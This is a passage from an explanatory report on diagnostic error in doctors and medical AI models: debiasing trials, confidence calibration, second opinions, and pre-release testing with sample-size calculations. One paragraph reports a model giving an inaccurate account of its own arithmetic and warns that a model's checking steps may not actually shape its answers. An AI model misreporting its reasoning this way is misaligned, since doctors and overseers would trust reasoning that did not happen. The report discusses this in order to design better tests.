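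The other possibility, having the model list alternatives before it chooses, also rests on analogy. The 21 leading models tested on written cases were weakest at listing possible diagnoses, and Lambe's study of students shows that people can list the right diagnosis without choosing it. A single, concrete instruction has more direct support. When Kim and Jung told models that the options might not include a valid answer, the models picked wrong options much less often, and the safety prompt that Handler and colleagues used had a similar effect.

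### Teaching people about their biases

Some medical educators teach cognitive forcing, in which students learn to recognise biases, pause and correct for them. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues compared 145 final-year students who took a 90-minute seminar on two biases with 46 who did not. One of the biases was a form of premature closure, in which a doctor finds one diagnosis and stops looking for a second.

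More than three weeks later, the students diagnosed cases from X-rays and heart tracings. When a patient had two conditions, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for the second. In cases designed to suggest a common diagnosis, both groups named the correct but uncommon one 45% of the time.

The researchers also included patients with only one condition. In these cases, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others named a second condition that wasn't there. Both groups were therefore no less likely to add a diagnosis when there was no second condition to find. Using only cases with two conditions would have hidden this, just as testing a model only on flawed lists would not reveal that it rejects every list.

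The trial could have missed a modest benefit. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 points, and the researchers assigned whole rotations of students instead of randomising individuals. But in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman and colleagues also conclude that teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. Mamede's trial tested the second approach by training residents to tell similar diseases apart.

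A review by Monash Health (2020), an Australian hospital network, describes a randomised trial in which an online debiasing tool had no measurable effect on bias. Think-aloud interviews nevertheless suggested that the technique improved the quality of people's thinking. Reasoning that sounds more careful therefore does not necessarily lead to better decisions.

Results from training people to avoid cognitive biases are somewhat more encouraging outside medicine. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) found that such training made students less prone to bias, by 0.26 standard deviations on average. However, all 54 trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their design, and it is uncertain whether the benefit lasts outside the classroom.

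For a model, the equivalent is a prompt that describes the error it should avoid. In Griot's experiments with GPT-4o, a warning that the right answer might be missing worked better than an explanation of how the researchers had built the test. This suggests that the content of the prompt matters, and that a longer explanation of the problem isn't necessarily better than a short instruction about what to check. Neither prompt taught the model about biases in general, and Sherbino's result would apply to such prompts only by analogy.

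### Feedback and second opinions

Doctors often never learn whether their diagnoses were right. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* describes an experiment in which 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. They were randomly assigned to receive no feedback, feedback on whether they were right, or that feedback with an explanation. All of them then diagnosed 10 more without feedback. Confidence accounted for 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns who had received no feedback, 12% among those who had received simple feedback and 19% among those who had also received explanations.

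The improvement is encouraging, but the interns may have become better at reading X-rays rather than at judging their own accuracy. The test also followed immediately, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

A model whose weights stay fixed doesn't learn from its mistakes, so the hospital has to record outcomes and use them. If a model assigns 90% confidence to 200 diagnoses and 140 turn out to be right, the hospital can treat the model's 90% confidence as a 70% chance of being right and decide whether that is high enough to act on.

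This correction can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the model is equally confident in both. The two MedGemma models that Du and colleagues tested were extremely confident in most of their answers, many of which were wrong. Giving all those answers the same lower confidence would be more accurate, but a doctor still wouldn't know which ones to check. Rewarding accurate confidence estimates during training addresses that problem more directly.

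The evidence on second opinions is more limited. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that their effects vary in pathology and radiology, and links cross-checks between doctors to fewer adverse events. In a rough counterpart for AI, Kalai and colleagues had models answer factual questions twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer correct answers but did better under scoring that deducted a point for each mistake.

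The value of a second opinion depends on whether the two readers make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the hospital sends every disagreement to a doctor. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both are right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and both give the same wrong answer

0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%

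of the time. The doctor sees the remaining 35%. Mistakes that reach the patient without a doctor's review fall from 20% to 1.3%. If the second model always repeats the first, the doctor sees nothing and mistakes stay at 20%.

Asking the same model again may not catch an error, because the models that Kim and colleagues tested on trick questions often repeated the same wrong answer. A specialised model and its base counterpart share most of their training, so they may share many errors. A model from another developer is a more promising second reader, but the two models could still agree on a wrong answer if both learned from exams where the listed options always included a right one.

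Referring cases to a person avoids some errors but takes up that person's time. It helps only if the model refers mostly the cases it would have got wrong. Hospitals may also have few ways to catch the errors that remain. According to *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, dedicated programmes to address diagnostic error remain uncommon, and researchers are only beginning to evaluate the practices that experts recommend.

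### Where doctors and models differ

A model is much easier to study than a doctor, who can't judge a case afresh once she has seen it. A model in a new session has no memory of the last one, so a tester can give it the same question with and without the right answer, or with one symptom changed, and attribute a consistent difference in its answers to the change.

Software can also enforce a procedure by rejecting a model's answer until the model has filled in every step. In the experiment by Bass and colleagues, specialists did not produce a diagnostic scheme in 70% of the cases where the instructions called for one.

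But a model may complete a checking step that has no effect on its answer. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. A medical model could likewise list findings against its first diagnosis without those findings affecting its final choice. People's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable too, but a model can produce a fluent account for every case, and a busy doctor may take it as evidence of careful reasoning.

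A tester should judge a safeguard by whether it changes answers in the right direction. If a model gives a fever as its reason for diagnosing an infection, the tester can remove the fever from the case description and see whether the model becomes less likely to make that diagnosis.

Scale also makes errors more serious. Two doctors who settle on a diagnosis too early will usually do so with different patients, but a fault in a widely used model can affect the same kind of patient in every hospital that uses it. This is a good reason to look for the fault before release.

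### Testing a specialised model before release

The basic test gives the specialised model and its base counterpart, both with ordinary assistant training, the same questions and instructions. The questions should come from the specialised model's field and at least one other, such as law, and should include four kinds from each field.

| Form | Answerable version | Unanswerable version | Best response to the unanswerable version |
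|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The right option is listed | The right option is deleted | Reject every option |
| Open question | The case is complete | A decisive finding is removed | Ask for the finding |

Experts in each field should check every altered question, because a second-best treatment may still be a sensible choice and a case may still be solvable without the finding. The developer should also keep the questions out of the training data.

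Each multiple-choice question should let the model choose an option, reject them all, say that it doesn't know, or ask for more information. Recording these responses separately shows whether a model that often abstains has noticed that the list of options is flawed or is just unsure. Since small changes in wording can greatly change how often models abstain, the tester should use several versions of the instructions and report the results for each.

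The tester should set the penalty for a wrong answer before seeing any results, and state it in the prompt. For both models, the tester should report accuracy on answerable questions, the share of those questions that the model wrongly refused, the false-action rate and the total score. The total alone could hide a much higher false-action rate in the specialised model if its accuracy had risen enough to offset it.

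A smaller test of revision could start some of a model's replies with a right answer and others with a wrong one. The tester would then count wrong answers corrected and right answers abandoned separately, as Lambe and colleagues did with students. If a model corrects 30 answers but changes 40 right ones to wrong, its revisions don't show that it has become more careful.

These tests should be run first on the two models without extra safeguards, to isolate the effect of specialization, and then on the finished product with its search tools, warnings and referral rules, to show what doctors and patients will get. A product may pass the second round only because its safeguards compensate for a weakness revealed in the first, and it would then become unsafe if a customer removed them.

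### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the base model's false-action rate is 50% and the specialised version's is 60%. If the test has only 115 items with no valid option, as MetaMedQA does, the 95% confidence interval for this 10-point rise is about −3 to 23 points, assuming the two models' errors are unrelated.

To work out how many items are enough, let d be the rise that the tester wants to detect and s the share of items on which only one of the two models picks a listed answer. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of items is roughly

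n = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d².

If the errors are unrelated, s is 50% in this example, so n = 7.85 × (0.50 − 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 385. A specialised model will probably behave much like its base model on most questions, which makes s smaller and reduces the n required.

| Items on which only one model picks an option | Items needed to detect a 10-point rise | Chance of detecting it with 115 items |
|---|---|---|
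| 50% | 385 | 33% |
| 30% | 228 | 51% |
| 20% | 150 | 69% |

These counts include only sound items. If experts reject 32% of the altered questions, as in the study by Bedi and colleagues, the tester must start with about 570 to end up with 385.

Testing whether the problem is specific to medicine requires more test items. If the false-action rate rises by 10 points on medical questions and not at all on legal ones, detecting that difference takes about 460 items in each field, assuming that on 30% of them exactly one of the two models picks an option.

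A developer who wants to show that specialization did no harm needs an even larger test. A test with 115 items could easily miss a rise of 10 points, so finding no significant rise proves little. With s again at 30%, the test needs about 940 items to have an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than 5 points when the true rise is zero.

Running a model thousands of times on the same 115 items wouldn't solve this. It would measure the false-action rate on those items very precisely, but they would still be only 115 examples of the cases the model will face.
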